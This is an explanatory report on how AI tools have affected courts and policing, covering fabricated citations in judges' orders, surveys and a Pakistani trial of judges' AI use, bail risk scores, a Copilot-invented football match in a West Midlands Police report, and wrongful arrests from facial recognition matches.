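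The appeals court held that the commissioner had abused her discretion. Family courts have wide freedom in such decisions, and an appeals court steps in only when a judge goes outside the range the law permits. The court reasoned that relying "in material part" on fictional cases is always outside that range, because a judge who does so is not applying genuine principles of law. The law firm AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* quotes this part of the ruling at length.

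Torres still lost the appeal because he had forfeited the objection. A party who does not raise an error in the trial court usually cannot rely on it later, and Torres's side had written this error into the order and complained only much later. The court fined Bonar $5,000 and referred her to the State Bar.

Forfeiture is useful because it gives the trial judge a chance to fix a mistake easily and stops lawyers from keeping an objection in reserve in case they lose. Without it, a lawyer could put a fake case into an order and later use it to get the order cancelled. But in this dispute the fake cases came from Munoz's side, and she kept the result they had helped to produce. The public also has an interest in court orders that rest on real law, and neither party can waive that interest. Appeals courts can usually overlook a forfeiture. Sending the order back for the commissioner to rewrite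 without the fake cases, as the Georgia Supreme Court did in Payne's case, would have taken little effort and seems the better course.

Some lawyers want a stricter rule. A party who appeals normally has to show that an error probably affected the outcome. Under what some US courts call the "tipsy coachman" doctrine, an appeals court can also uphold a right result that the trial judge reached for wrong reasons. In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, Mixon (2026), who manages attorneys at a California appeals court, argues that fabricated authority should lead to reversal every time, with no need to show that it mattered. He reasons that reviewing judges cannot follow how a trial judge reached a decision if it rests on cases that do not exist.

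Automatic reversal works well when the argument depended on the fake case. It works less well when the fake was cited with five real cases that all support the same point, because the winner, who may have done nothing wrong, would have to go through the whole dispute again. The California court's phrase "in material part" allows for this distinction, but someone then has to work out how much a fake case influenced a judge.

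### Orders drafted with AI in chambers

When the error comes from the judge's own staff, neither side has seen the text before the judge issues it. On 23 July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings with such errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion that misstated the outcomes of cases and contained fake quotations, according to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. Neals later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT. The other judge was Henry Wingate of Mississippi, whose case became much more serious.

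Mississippi had passed a law, House Bill 1193, that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students and organisations sued, and on 20 July 2025 Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law for a short time until the court can hear the arguments properly. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, and Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, list what was wrong with it:

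- It named 11 people and organisations as plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association.
- It listed two state officials as defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles.
- It cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record.
- It stated, without evidence, that three universities or colleges had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law.
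- It attributed four phrases to the law, such as "critical race theory", that the law does not contain.

Few of these errors concern case law, so a lawyer who looked up every citation would have missed most of them. Catching those required comparing the order with the list of parties, the evidence and the text of the law. The state's lawyers did so within two days and asked Wingate to clarify.

Wingate took the order off the docket, the court's public list of filings, and replaced it with a corrected version dated 20 July. The state asked him to put the original back, marked as superseded. He refused, called the errors clerical and wrote that no further explanation was warranted, according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. The corrected version still cited a 1974 case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*,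 which Mississippi Today reporters looked for that July and could not find.

Wingate explained the errors only after a senator asked him to. Grassley (2025), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, set out the errors in a letter to him on 6 October. Wingate (2025) replied two weeks later through the Administrative Office of the US Courts. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the docket, and that someone had mistakenly posted the draft before it went through his chambers' usual levels of review. He said he had removed the original so that nobody would cite it in future cases. By "clerical" he meant that staff had failed to confirm some information, and that the core legal reasoning was sound.

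This account may be accurate about the first order, but it does not explain why *Cousins*, an invented case, was still in the corrected version. That version came out after the state had complained, when everyone in chambers had a strong reason to check it. Wingate does not mention the case in his letter. Either nobody checked the corrected order's citations, or someone checked them and failed to catch a case that journalists could not find. Either would suggest that the problem went beyond posting the wrong draft.

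### The Fifth Circuit's decision

Wingate then issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a lawsuit continues, and the state appealed. News From The States reports that before the hearing, the Fifth Circuit's clerk told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether another judge should take over. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeals judge asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not influenced Wingate's decision. Such confidence seems hard to justify, which is a point in favour of Mixon's proposal.

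On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the panel vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case to another judge. Mississippi can enforce the law again in the meantime. Judge Jerry Smith wrote of "extraordinarily grave errors" and called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". He added in a footnote that the panel was "lucky" to have seen the original order. It had a copy only because the state had attached one to a later motion.

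The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction on Wingate. It is unclear from the decision what consequences the fabrications alone would have had for him, because most of them were in the restraining order, not the later injunction under review, and the panel also found that he had misread Supreme Court precedents. Smith accused the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of manipulating the law to serve a policy agenda. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, agreed with the result but joined only the final paragraph of the opinion. The plaintiffs can ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case.

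The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Case | Source of the error | Who found it | Fate of the order | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* | Apparently the winning side's lawyer | The losing side | Vacated, new hearing | $2,500 for the lawyer |
| *Payne* | Prosecutor | Georgia Supreme Court | Vacated, court must write a new one | Six-month suspension from that court for the prosecutor |
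| *Henry County Schools* | Plaintiffs' lawyer | Appeals court | Overturned | None reported |
| *Torres Campos and Munoz* | Winning side's lawyer, then the losing side's | The losing side, too late | Still in force | $5,000 for the winning side's lawyer |
| Judge Neals | Intern | Lawyers in the case | Withdrawn | None reported |
| Judge Wingate | Law clerk | State's lawyers, then reporters | Replaced, later injunction vacated | None for the judge, who lost the case |

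Courts fined or suspended a lawyer in three of the six cases and a judge in none. The table cannot include orders that nobody appealed or complained about, so it is not a fair sample. Orders in cases between two people who cannot afford lawyers are especially likely to be missing.

### What can hold a judge to account?

Appeal is the usual remedy for a judge's mistake. It corrects the order, but the person who appeals spends money and time on it, while the judge usually loses only some reputation. The San Diego commissioner who signed the order about Kyra is now a Superior Court judge (Daily Journal, *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*, 2026).

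Reassignment affects judges more directly, since it publicly removes them from the case. The Fifth Circuit calls this an extraordinary power that it rarely uses. It applies two tests, one of which is whether an outside observer could reasonably doubt the judge's impartiality, and it found that Wingate's conduct met both. Carelessness alone may not meet them, so a judge who admitted an AI error at once and left the original order on the docket might well keep the case.

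Anyone can also file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge. Under the Fifth Circuit rules, the chief judge of the circuit reviews the complaint and can dismiss it, close it because the judge has already taken corrective action, or appoint a special committee to investigate. A complaint cannot simply dispute whether a ruling was correct. A complaint about an invented case might be allowed if it concerned the failure to check the citation or the removal of an order from public view. But a judge who had since tightened the review of drafts could argue that this was enough corrective action. States have their own bodies for disciplining judges. In Payne's case, the Georgia Supreme Court noted that its ruling did not affect any proceedings that the state's Judicial Qualifications Commission might bring, so the trial judge could still be disciplined.

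AFP reported in November 2023 that Brazil's National Council of Justice was investigating Jefferson Rodrigues, a federal judge, over a ruling that contained false precedents from ChatGPT. Rodrigues called the error a mere mistake and pointed to judges' heavy workload.

Most prevention depends on rules that judges make for their own chambers. Neals now has a written ban on clerks and interns using AI in drafting, along with several levels of review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Such a ban is hard to enforce because a judge can't tell from a fluent draft whether an intern used ChatGPT. Wingate requires a second clerk to review each draft independently, and staff must print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final version. The printing rule is more promising because nobody can print a case that does not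 exist, and a missing printout is easy to notice. It would have caught *Cousins*, but not the 11 false plaintiffs or the four missing witnesses. To catch those, Wingate would need a similar rule requiring staff to attach the relevant page of the record for each fact.

The federal judiciary as a whole has only light guidance. A task force at the Administrative Office issued guidance on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals. It permits "use of and experimentation with AI tools" and suggests that users consider whether to disclose it. The office described the guidance as temporary suggestions until it could develop more permanent policies. In October 2026, Robinson still listed formal rules for judges' chambers as something to watch for.

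Rules for lawyers are changing faster. In July 2026 a trial judge in Atlanta issued a *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026), which covers proposed orders as well as briefs and applies to people without lawyers. It makes the person who drafts the text responsible for checking the citations, which can help the judge who signs it. But according to ArcaMax, the California appeals court wrote that both the parties and the court must verify the citations in every order, so a lawyer's certificate should not replace the judge's own check.

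### Should judges face penalties too?

The same appeals court treated a lawyer and a judge differently within eight months. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined Heather Hersh $2,500 for false quotations and evasive answers about a single brief. Smith sat on that panel as well. Judge Wingate was not fined, although his order contained invented parties and witnesses and he at first refused to explain it. A lawyer who removed a false filing from the record and declined to explain it would probably be suspended.

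Judicial independence is the main reason for the difference. If someone could fine judges for bad rulings, governments and rich litigants could punish rulings they disliked, and judges might decide cases with that in mind. For this reason US law generally protects judges from lawsuits over their decisions, and the Constitution forbids cutting a federal judge's pay. Wingate's case shows how easily a disciplinary process could move from judging errors to judging the politics of rulings. He had blocked a politically divisive law, the senator who questioned him belongs to the party that had promoted it in Mississippi, and Smith's opinion moved from invented witnesses to an alleged policy agenda within a few lines.

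Whether a witness exists is a question of fact, not legal opinion. A narrow duty to confirm that the parties, evidence, quotations and authorities in an order are real would leave judges free to interpret them. Other judges could enforce this duty through the existing complaint process, with a public reprimand for repeated or concealed failures. The case for fines is weaker because judges handle many orders and depend on staff, and fear of a penalty could make them slower to admit an error. In the cases in section 2, courts wanted lawyers to come forward quickly, and they should want the same from judges.

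Judges who are open about using AI already take some risk. One Texas district judge told the *Wall Street Journal* how he had used AI to help with parts of an election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that a Fifth Circuit panel then commented on the interview in an opinion, though the panel was not sure he was discussing the case before it. The panel warned that the public must not come to think that judges outsource their decisions. That concern is reasonable, but other judges may conclude that it is safer to keep quiet about using AI.

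Courts could keep every withdrawn order on the docket and mark it as superseded, which would be a simpler reform than any penalty. Wingate feared that people would cite the flawed version, but a label on each page would remove most of that risk. The parties and the appeals court could then see what had changed without relying on one side to have saved a copy.

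## How far do judges rely on AI when they decide?

Surveys and trials are a better guide to how judges ordinarily use AI than court orders with invented cases, which come to light only when someone catches the mistake. In the US, most federal judges who answered a recent survey had tried AI, mainly for legal research, and almost none said they used it to decide cases. In Pakistan, where researchers had the chat logs, a minority of requests asked for the ruling or the reasoning behind it. Neither study measured how often judges follow incorrect AI outputs. Older research on risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court, found that judges often departed from them.

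### What US federal judges report

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in December 2025. The survey covered bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 responded. More than 60% of them had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common task was legal research (30%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks, five used AI to inform decisions, two to make them, and two to draft documents for filing in a case. It is unclear what the two judges who ticked "make decisions" meant by it.

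Judges also disagree about what counts as using AI. About half ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 who had just said that they used one of the listed tools. Research can also be hard to separate from deciding. If a judge asks an AI tool whether a late claim is still valid and accepts the answer, that answer has decided the case. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes a magistrate judge in Florida who used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

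The survey probably understates AI use by staff, who were the source of the errors in the Neals and Wingate orders. Judges reported somewhat more AI research by others in their chambers (39.8%) than by themselves, and some did not know what their clerks used. After finishing a memo, one clerk asked an AI tool, out of curiosity, to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI memo were fake. Another judge had heard of an AI summary of a transcript that included a witness who never testified.

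Sixty-nine of the 112 federal judges who answered the researchers' survey had used an AI tool. The 112 were part of a random sample of 502 judges. In Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, Linna calls that sample a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges. But the judges chose whether to answer, and the researchers' margin of error of 9 percentage points covers only random sampling error, not differences between those who answered and those who didn't. If none of the 390 who didn't answer had used an AI tool, the share among all 502 would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%.

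Neither extreme is likely, but nobody knows whether the judges who didn't reply use AI more or less than those who did. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to answer. Others may have preferred not to answer, since Neals and Wingate had publicly explained their errors less than two months earlier. The mix of courts matters less. Bankruptcy judges replied most often, but weighting each group by its real size still puts weekly or daily use at about 22%.

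The survey is good evidence that many federal judges have tried AI and that few will say they use it to decide, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. The rate based on two judges in 110 is especially uncertain, because with a sample that small, the true number could be anywhere from a handful of the 1,738 judges to more than 100.

### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) studied both what judges did with AI and what they said about it. They recruited 1,559 trial judges in 118 court districts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts have little help with research or drafting.

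The researchers built an assistant called JudgeGPT, which combines a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family with a store of about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes. Like the legal research tools in section 2, it answers from retrieved passages. It retrieves ten for each question, and the judge can open its footnotes to read the source. A hidden instruction tells the model to cite only the cases it receives. The researchers assigned the judges at random to three groups.

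| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Six lectures on using the tool and checking its answers |
| Access only | 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times each and sent more than 200 prompts. Judges given access but no training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50 prompts. In the control group, more than half of the judges who answered the later survey said they used generative AI in their work at least once a week.

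Mehmood and colleagues found that courts with more trained judges closed more cases. In the median district, a fifth of the judges had received the targeted training by spring 2024. The researchers estimate that such a district closed 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no trained judges, equal to 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals fell slightly, by about 0.15 per 1,000 closed cases from an average of 19.

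The estimate of extra cases is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. Court statistics cover whole districts and ended in 2024, before the control group had started its course. The researchers therefore compared districts with many trained judges to districts with few, before and after March 2024. Judges had volunteered for the trial, so some districts may have had more trained judges partly because people there were already keen to modernise. The districts looked similar beforehand, and the result holds when the researchers leave out any one region. But the number of cases closed in Pakistan rose by half in 2024, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million. If districts with more volunteers contributed more to that rise for some other reason, the estimate would wrongly include those extra cases as an effect of JudgeGPT.

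The effect also looks too large for the amount of use. If a fifth of the judges produced a 6.3% rise, each of them closed about 32% more cases. In an average district, that means about 450 extra cases per trained judge, yet each had sent the tool roughly 200 prompts. The course may have improved their work in other ways, but an effect this large needs to be confirmed with later data. The paper's summary table also lists values as high as 48 for the share of trained judges, which is impossible, so either the table or the underlying measure contains a mistake.

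### What the judges asked JudgeGPT to do

The chat logs are the most direct evidence on reliance. A classification prompt sorted conversations using only what the judge had typed, not JudgeGPT's replies. The average judge asked how to rule in a particular case in 7.8% of their conversations. One judge described two brothers fighting over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

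A broader category, which Mehmood and colleagues call substantive delegation, made up 18.1% of conversations. It covers requests to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. The paper does not count requests for reasoning separately. More than half of conversations were only requests for information, such as an explanation of a legal term or procedure.

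Judges varied widely around these averages. Half of them asked for a ruling in less than 1% of their conversations, so a fairly small group made most of these requests. The logs also don't show how judges used the answers. A judge may ask how to rule and then ignore the answer, or ask only to test a view already formed. Another may ask an abstract legal question and adopt the answer without opening any footnotes, which the classification would count as seeking information.

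Some AI-generated text did end up in the judgments. A detection tool classified about 15% of the text in the control group's later opinions as AI-generated, and the share was roughly 8 percentage points higher among trained judges who used JudgeGPT. Detection tools make mistakes, and these figures don't show whether judges used AI to polish their sentences or to supply their reasoning.

Targeted training changed the kind of help judges sought. Trained judges asked more often for edits and summaries than judges who had access only, and less often for answers to open legal questions, which they had learned in the course were prone to hallucination. They also more often decided the outcome themselves before telling JudgeGPT what to write. This is encouraging, but the paper does not report how much delegation fell, if at all. Trained judges sent more than four times as many prompts, so unless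 the share of delegated work fell by about three-quarters, they delegated more in total than judges without the training.

The number of active JudgeGPT users fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of about 1,500 registered. Judges may have moved to newer chatbots or lost interest.

### Why fewer appeals do not show that the decisions were right

How often people appeal depends on money, time and the chance of winning, as well as on the quality of the decision. At 19 appeals per 1,000 closed cases, about 98% of decisions go unchallenged, and some of those are surely wrong. A fluently written judgment could even discourage a losing party who ought to appeal.

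A change in the mix of cases can also hide a rise in appeals. If the extra cases in the trial were all simple ones that nobody would contest, that 6.3% increase in cases would by itself have lowered the appeal rate by more than 1 per 1,000. The estimated fall was only 0.15 per 1,000, so appeals among the remaining cases would have risen by about 5%. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published rate does not rule it out. The fall is also so small that it is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. A better measure would be how often higher courts reverse the decisions, but Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years for that data.

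The researchers also compared judges' opinions from before and after the training. Length and readability hardly changed. A language model picked the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for the control group, though this difference could be due to chance. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, so the model is a reasonable stand-in for a lawyer reading an opinion.

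But a lawyer who reads only the opinion cannot tell whether it describes the evidence correctly, and an order that invents a witness may still read very well. Another text measure counts references to statutes and precedents, so an invented case would raise the score. To find out whether the decisions were right, the researchers could check every citation in a sample of opinions and have experienced judges decide the same cases from the full files, without knowing the original outcomes. Experienced judges also disagree, but a rise in clear errors would still be visible.

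### Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Courts used statistical predictions long before language models. A risk score typically combines a few facts about a defendant, such as age and past convictions, into a number. Judges may see the score when they set bail or choose a sentence. Risk scoring systems are much simpler than JudgeGPT and don't draft anything for a judge to sign.

The best-known legal challenge is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge had violated his rights by considering scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose vendor kept its formula secret, when sentencing him to six years in prison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge must also give other reasons for the sentence, and reports containing the scores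 must carry written warnings about the secret formula and possible bias against minority defendants. These limits are hard to enforce because a judge can almost always find other reasons for a sentence, and nobody can tell from those reasons whether the score changed the outcome.

Studies of many cases can show whether risk scores influence judges on average. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to a risk score but also systematically departed from its recommendations. An earlier version of the paper reports longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores, and suggests that judges used the scores less over time. The scores did not detectably improve public safety, and imprisonment did not fall.

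Such departures are not necessarily mistakes, because a score only predicts reoffending and a sentence also has to reflect blame. For example, a judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves leniency even though youth raises the predicted risk. But judges can also use scores unfairly. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, in which risk information led judges to give harsher sentences to relatively poor defendants but not to affluent ones.

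Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report a randomised trial that tested accuracy directly. The judge received recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and decided without them in others. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Randomisation addresses this problem because both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released.

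Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the tool, the judge releases 700, of whom 600 behave well and 100 reoffend. With it, the judge releases 720, of whom 615 behave well and 105 reoffend. The tool leads to five more wrong releases but 15 fewer wrong detentions, because 15 more well-behaved people go free, so the judge makes ten fewer mistakes overall. The researchers can work out this difference without knowing how many people the judge wrongly detained in either group.

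In the real trial, the recommendations did not make judges' decisions to impose cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score alone, or with a language model, gave worse results. The language model is now out of date, so that comparison may not hold for current ones. A newer trial in Utah, described in *Triage Score* (2026), should help explain why judges depart from the assessment, because its data contain all the information judges had when they decided, including the police's written grounds for the arrest.

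*Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. It also describes large differences between judges in asylum cases, even when courts assign the cases at random. Judges who override a score therefore have no reliable standard of their own to use instead.

### When do judges defer heavily?

Bail and sentencing judges often departed from scores, while the judges in section 3 signed whole orders without looking up the cases in them. The most likely reason is that rejecting a draft order takes more work than ignoring a score. The judge has to write another order or send the draft back, so signing is the easiest way to finish the case. If so, a ready-to-sign order would be riskier than a score, even if the score is less accurate.

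Showing judges the basis for an AI output does not ensure that they check it, because they also need time and some reason for doubt. The false citations in draft orders were easy to check, but the judges did not look. A judge could not have checked COMPAS's formula, which was secret, though secrecy may make judges warier. It would help to know how often judges opened JudgeGPT's footnotes, and whether they did so more when the answer surprised them.

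Judges probably also rely more on AI when they don't already have a view. At a bail hearing, the judge hears from both sides and can form an opinion to compare with the risk score, but a judge who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar point of law has nothing to compare the answer with. The lawyers in the case can challenge the answer, but only if they see it before the judge rules. Research in chambers usually stays private, so they may first see the answer in the order.

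Part of the contrast may come from what researchers can measure. Courts record scores, so researchers can easily count how often judges depart from them. Nobody records what a judge would have written without a draft, so deference to a draft is hard to detect unless it contains an obvious error. For a fairer comparison, researchers could give judges simulated cases with draft orders, some containing planted errors, and ask half of the judges to write down their own ruling before reading the draft. They could then count how many of the errors remained in the orders each group signed.

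## What happens when police treat an AI output as fact?

An opposing lawyer can look for errors in an AI output used in court, but police often act on one before the person affected has heard of it. Magistrates, council committees and others who rely on what police tell them rarely have their own source of information. In England, a police report on the risks of a football match cited an earlier match that Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had invented. In the US, officers have jailed people after facial recognition software picked them out as looking like a suspect.

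### The match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police had to advise the city's safety advisory group, a panel of council, police and other local representatives that recommends conditions for such events. The force wanted to know when Maccabi had last played in the UK. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, later told MPs that the national football policing system held nothing on the club's visits because nobody had recorded any incidents at them. The lack of records suggested that earlier visits had gone quietly.

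Staff kept searching anyway. On 5 September an intelligence manager asked Copilot, and the force ended up with a supposed match against West Ham on 9 November 2023. West Ham actually played the Greek club Olympiacos that day.

Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, described in a letter to MPs how the error spread. The manager emailed the result to the silver commander, who ran the tactical planning and noted it in his plan. The manager repeated it at a senior planning meeting on 17 September, and it appeared in a report dated 23 October to the safety group. With each new document it looked less like a search result and more like police intelligence. Nobody asked London's Metropolitan Police, which would have known whether the match took place.

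On 1 December an MP on the Home Affairs Committee suggested to Guildford that the match came from an AI search. He denied this, blamed "social media scraping" and called the error immaterial, according to UK Parliament's transcript. On 6 January he told the committee "We do not use AI" and said that an officer had found the match through Google, UK Parliament's record shows. Three days later he learned that Copilot had been used, then wrote to the committee to correct his evidence and apologise.

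The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that Guildford did not intentionally mislead MPs, because nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing. But others in the force knew by then, and he had been on notice since December that MPs suspected AI had been used. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, which may help explain why staff did not mention it at first.

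### How much did the AI error matter?

The invented match probably did not cause the ban. Cooke (2026), then chief inspector of constabulary, set out the order of events in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. The safety group decided on 16 October to allow away supporters no tickets, after two spoken briefings that did not mention the West Ham match. The written report, which did mention it, reached the group eight days later. The report still mattered, because the chair had promised to use it to reconsider the decision from scratch, and the ban stood. But commanders had known of the supposed match since September and had kept planning to host the away supporters.

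A video call on 1 October with Dutch police, who had dealt with violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, changed their minds. Copilot may have done more damage in the account of Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. Police included some of the AI-sourced material in a letter to the safety group on 10 October, before the decision. The committee does not say which claims these were, and the force attributes much of its account to the Dutch call. Nobody recorded that call, and the officer who took handwritten notes threw them away after turning them into an email. The public record therefore does not show how much of the Amsterdam account came from AI.

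Cooke listed eight errors in the written report. These four show how mixed their origins were.

| Claim in the police report | What inspectors found | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | No such match | Copilot |
| 5,000 officers deployed in Amsterdam | 1,200, according to Dutch police | The silver commander's estimate |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group | Disputed: the Dutch call, Copilot or both |
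| Serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver | Unclear |

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force. Jacques (2026), in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, reports that the inspectorate defines this as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming what one already believes. It differs from automation bias, in which people trust an output because a machine produced it. All the errors except the one about the West Ham match made the disorder in Amsterdam, or the visiting fans' part in it, look worse, which supports Cooke's view. Careless copying from an unreliable tool should have produced some errors in the other direction, unless the questions put to Copilot were slanted, and nobody has published those questions.

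Several failings had nothing to do with AI. The force consulted local Jewish representatives only after recommending the ban. It also left the officer in charge of intelligence out of preparing the written report, so some of the material never went through the usual checks. The safety group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards, although official Dutch accounts of the violence were public. Police also had grounds for concern, including intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves against the visitors. Given all this, the group might well have barred the away supporters even if police had not used Copilot.

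Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that Guildford retired after the Home Secretary said she no longer had confidence in him. The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced in August that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has made no findings yet.

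The inspectorate's final report recommends that chief constables quality-check any intelligence produced with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate also wants members of safety groups to declare when they have used AI. A declaration would have helped here, because a reader who knew the West Ham match came from Copilot would have had an obvious reason to look it up. The force has paused its use of Copilot, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*.

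### How a facial recognition lead becomes an arrest

Facial recognition software turns the face in a surveillance picture into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for each photograph in a database of, for example, police mugshots. It returns the closest faces, usually with similarity scores. Police policies commonly describe such a match as a lead, meaning a reason to investigate someone but not to arrest them.

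Suppose a database holds 10 million faces and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. A search for someone who is not in the database will still return about ten people, all innocent. A high similarity score does not solve this problem, because a score of 93% is the software's measure of how alike two pictures are. The chance that they show the same person could be far lower.

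After facial recognition software returns a match, detectives are supposed to look for independent evidence, but they often show the match to a witness in a photo lineup instead. The software has searched a huge database for the person who looks most like the culprit, so a witness may well pick that person whether or not he did it. The lineup therefore largely repeats the match, even though it looks like separate evidence. In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest by agreeing not to arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a lineup that directly followed one.

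In 2024, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant. A sheriff's office employee ran grainy surveillance photos through facial recognition software, which returned Robert Dillon as a match, though he lived more than 300 miles away. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* gives the similarity score as 93%. A restaurant worker then chose Dillon's photo from a lineup, and police obtained an arrest warrant, according to ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*.

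Police had run one independent check, a search of a licence-plate database, and found no sign of Dillon's car near the restaurant. The ACLU of Florida, part of the civil liberties group that represents him, alleges that they left out of the warrant application both this result and the fact that the suspect was a regular customer. Dillon had told them he had never been to the town. If the allegations are true, the judge who approved the warrant had no way to know how weak the match was. Dillon sued in June 2026, and these are his side's claims.

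New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman. Facial recognition had listed him as one of the possible matches, and the woman then picked him from a photo lineup. *The New York Times* reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Police could have compared his size with her description in seconds. Data from his phone, which officers did not check before the arrest, placed him miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case that July.

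The software's role is less certain in the case of Jalil Richardson, who spent more than 50 days in a Jacksonville jail as a suspected car thief. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he produced time sheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina. He complains that nobody checked whether he was even in Florida. The sheriff's office disputes that AI misidentification explains the arrest. *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit* (2026), which reports the dispute, also mentions the 2025 wrongful arrest of another Florida man, Beau Burgess.

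A wrongly arrested person can sue, but any compensation comes after the time in jail. Randal Reid of Georgia spent nearly a week in jail over a false facial recognition match by police in Louisiana. The sheriff's office there agreed to pay him $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how often police arrest the wrong person because of a facial recognition match. ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* counts a woman who spent six months in jail over a Maryland investigation as the fourteenth known case in the US. When police applied for the warrant, they did not tell the court that they had relied on facial recognition. Such omissions are one reason to think the true number is higher, because a defendant who never learns about the match cannot identify it as the cause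 of the arrest. A wrongly arrested person who has no alibi and pleads guilty to a lesser charge would not appear in the count either.

There is also no reliable total of searches or arrests to compare the fourteen with, so the figure doesn't show whether facial recognition causes more wrongful arrests than eyewitnesses do on their own. The evidence on how often police skip the independent check is better. In January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that, of 23 police departments with detailed records of their facial recognition use, 15 had arrested people without any other evidence connecting them to the crime. Those departments are not a random sample, but a proportion that high is hard to attribute to a few careless officers.

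### Police reports that AI drafts

Some US police now use AI to draft incident reports. The best-known tool is Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in gaps, edits the text and signs it. Prosecutors may then use the report to decide on charges, and the officer may reread it before testifying a year later.

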